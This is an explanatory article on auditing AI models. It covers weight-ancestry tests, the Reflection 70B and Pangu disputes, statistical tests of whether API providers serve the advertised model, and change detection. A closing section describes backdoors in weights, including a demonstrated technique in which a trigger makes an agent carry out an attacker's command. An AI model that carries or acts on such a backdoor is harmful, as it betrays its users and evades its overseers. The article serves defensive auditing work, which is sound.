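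The test was applied to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It did so even though one of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

This version requires both models to have the same architecture, and it fails if somebody has rearranged the neurons. A second version first lines up the neurons by their activations. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a calibrated test. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

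Zhu and colleagues define ancestry narrowly. They count a model as independent of another if it was trained from new random weights to imitate the other's answers, even though it may have acquired the other's unwanted behaviour.

### The Reflection 70B and Pangu disputes

Two well-known accusations rested on less rigorous evidence. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the best open model in the world. Other people who tested it could not reproduce its scores, and some suspected that the online version was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude. In a Hugging Face thread, gileneo's *Report*, one commenter cites as evidence the way the service split text into tokens and its answers to questions meant to reveal its identity. Another objects that anyone could run the model's weights, but the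 suspicion was about the online service, which might have been running something else.

VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) covers the response from Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the service. He denied using Claude, although he could reproduce some of the behaviour that had made users suspicious. He blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the high scores. The corrected score on one set of maths problems was 70.8%, down from 79.7%.

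Chaudhary also released the weights, the data and the training code, but only after almost a month. One Reddit user pointed out that this was long enough to fine-tune a new model that sometimes called itself Claude. The files released in October can't show what the service was running in September. VentureBeat reports that many people remained sceptical, and mentions no test that settled the matter.

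The second dispute was about weights. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an anonymous analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub suggested that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention weights. It also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

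The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei denied training Pangu from another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code, which would explain the copyright notice. Reusing published code is common and doesn't mean the weights were copied. The correlation of 0.927 is more relevant, but it is suspicious only if unrelated models usually score much lower.

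The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, although an archived copy remains. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused parts of Qwen, according to the summary of the Chinese press in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). None of this proves or disproves the accusation. Zhu and colleagues' second test would suit the question better because it works on models with different architectures.

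### What a paid service is running

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Llama. They can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. An auditor with the published weights could check for this by running the same prompt on their own copy and comparing the numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the numbers match exactly if both sides use the same type of processor, software and number format and divide the work between processors in the same way, but a customer rarely knows these details.

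The number of requests a server handles at once can also change the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect in 2025, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. Another team has since reduced the loss to about 34%. Few services are likely to accept such a loss just so that customers can check on them, so most tests compare many replies statistically.

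The best-known test of this kind is from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect replies to the same prompts from the service and from the published weights, then count how many characters match, position by position, in each pair of replies. If $k_{PP}$ is the average count for two replies from the published model, $k_{QQ}$ for two from the service, and $k_{PQ}$ for one of each, the difference is

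$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

Suppose the published model answers "cat" and "car", and the service answers "dog" and "dot". Replies from the same source match in two positions. Of the four mixed pairs, only "cat" and "dot" match, in one position, so the average is 0.25 matches and $D = 2 + 2 - 0.5 = 3.5$. If the service ran the published model, $D$ would be close to zero on average. The researchers work out how large $D$ gets by chance and flag a service whose $D$ is larger.

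They tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's and none of Together AI's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different company's model. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

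A difference doesn't have to mean a cheaper model, because honest companies also choose how random the replies are, penalise repetition or add their own instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated this test to allow for such choices. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test never detected a service that answered 10% of them with another model. The same happened to the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each reply from the service among replies from the auditor's own copy of the model. Some of the 11 endpoints from 2024 may therefore have been running the right model with unusual settings.

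TokenRhythm's own method measures how surprising each reply is to the advertised model. A token's surprisal $s_t$ is high when the model gave it a low probability, $H_t$ is the surprisal to expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The score for a whole reply is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Unusual settings tend to shift all the replies together, so the method first adjusts for the average. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, which are more likely to come from another model.

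The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 endpoints that the researchers had judged honest. When they replaced 10% of the replies with another model's, it detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected replies from Qwen3.6-27B, as served by its own developer, mixed in with those from the newer Qwen3.8-27B. When the share of replaced replies in that setting was 25%, it detected them only 7% of the time. The researchers made all these mixtures themselves, so the results don't show how often companies substitute another model's replies.

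There is more evidence of substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The GPT-5 offered by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

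The tool was right 96% of the time on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, but they treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that swap. Customers also got something different from some services that passed the fingerprint test. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

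### Services that change over time

If a service doesn't run open weights, an auditor can still compare its current outputs with earlier ones. Some services return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that these can reveal even a single step of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

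Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the replies. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly a model favours the top token. If two tokens have logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token becomes about 1% likelier than the other, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times likelier, so a service that used to vary between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

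Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they would otherwise be extremely rare. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints by sending very short inputs three times each and keeping the inputs that got different answers. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could usually tell a model from a copy with one extra step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year.

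Eight of 53 endpoints changed persistently during 23 days of monitoring. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others may have come from a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The method can't show what caused a change, because new hardware or software can have the same effect as new weights. It would probably flag a provider's switch to a backdoored model, but it would also flag routine maintenance.

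Some changes have causes other than the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot on X. They also describe faults in Anthropic's servers that made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

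The companies are in a much better position to compare versions, since they have the weights and the training records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published comparisons of their own models, including OpenAI's study of GPT-4o and its misaligned fine-tunes and Anthropic's study of the sleeper agents. But in those studies the researchers had created the bad behaviour themselves, so they weren't checking a model for unknown changes before its release.

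### Backdoors outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case, outside research, of a trigger-activated backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The known examples are demonstrations. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes one example, Lazarus, which adds a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining. When the trigger appears, an agent that uses the model carries out an attacker's command.

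Governments could also order a backdoor. In a research post, Origin looked for cases and found no public evidence that any state supplies its AI companies with one. It did find political censorship in the weights of Chinese models, whose developers must follow content rules and submit their models for testing before release. A sensitive topic sets off this behaviour much as a trigger would, but the rules are public and anyone who asks about the topic can see the effect.

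The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Few people check released models for backdoors, and their methods have missed many that researchers planted. Even if an auditor found one, it might be hard to tell whether anybody had planted it deliberately. Microsoft notes that accidental failures in developing or deploying a model can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

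Reports of "malicious models" on sharing sites usually concern program code in the model file, not backdoors in the weights. Some file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, and security companies have found uploads that use this to take over the user's computer. The weights in such a file may be normal. A scanner can look for the code without running the model, and formats that store only numbers prevent the problem, but neither measure would stop a backdoor trained into the weights.
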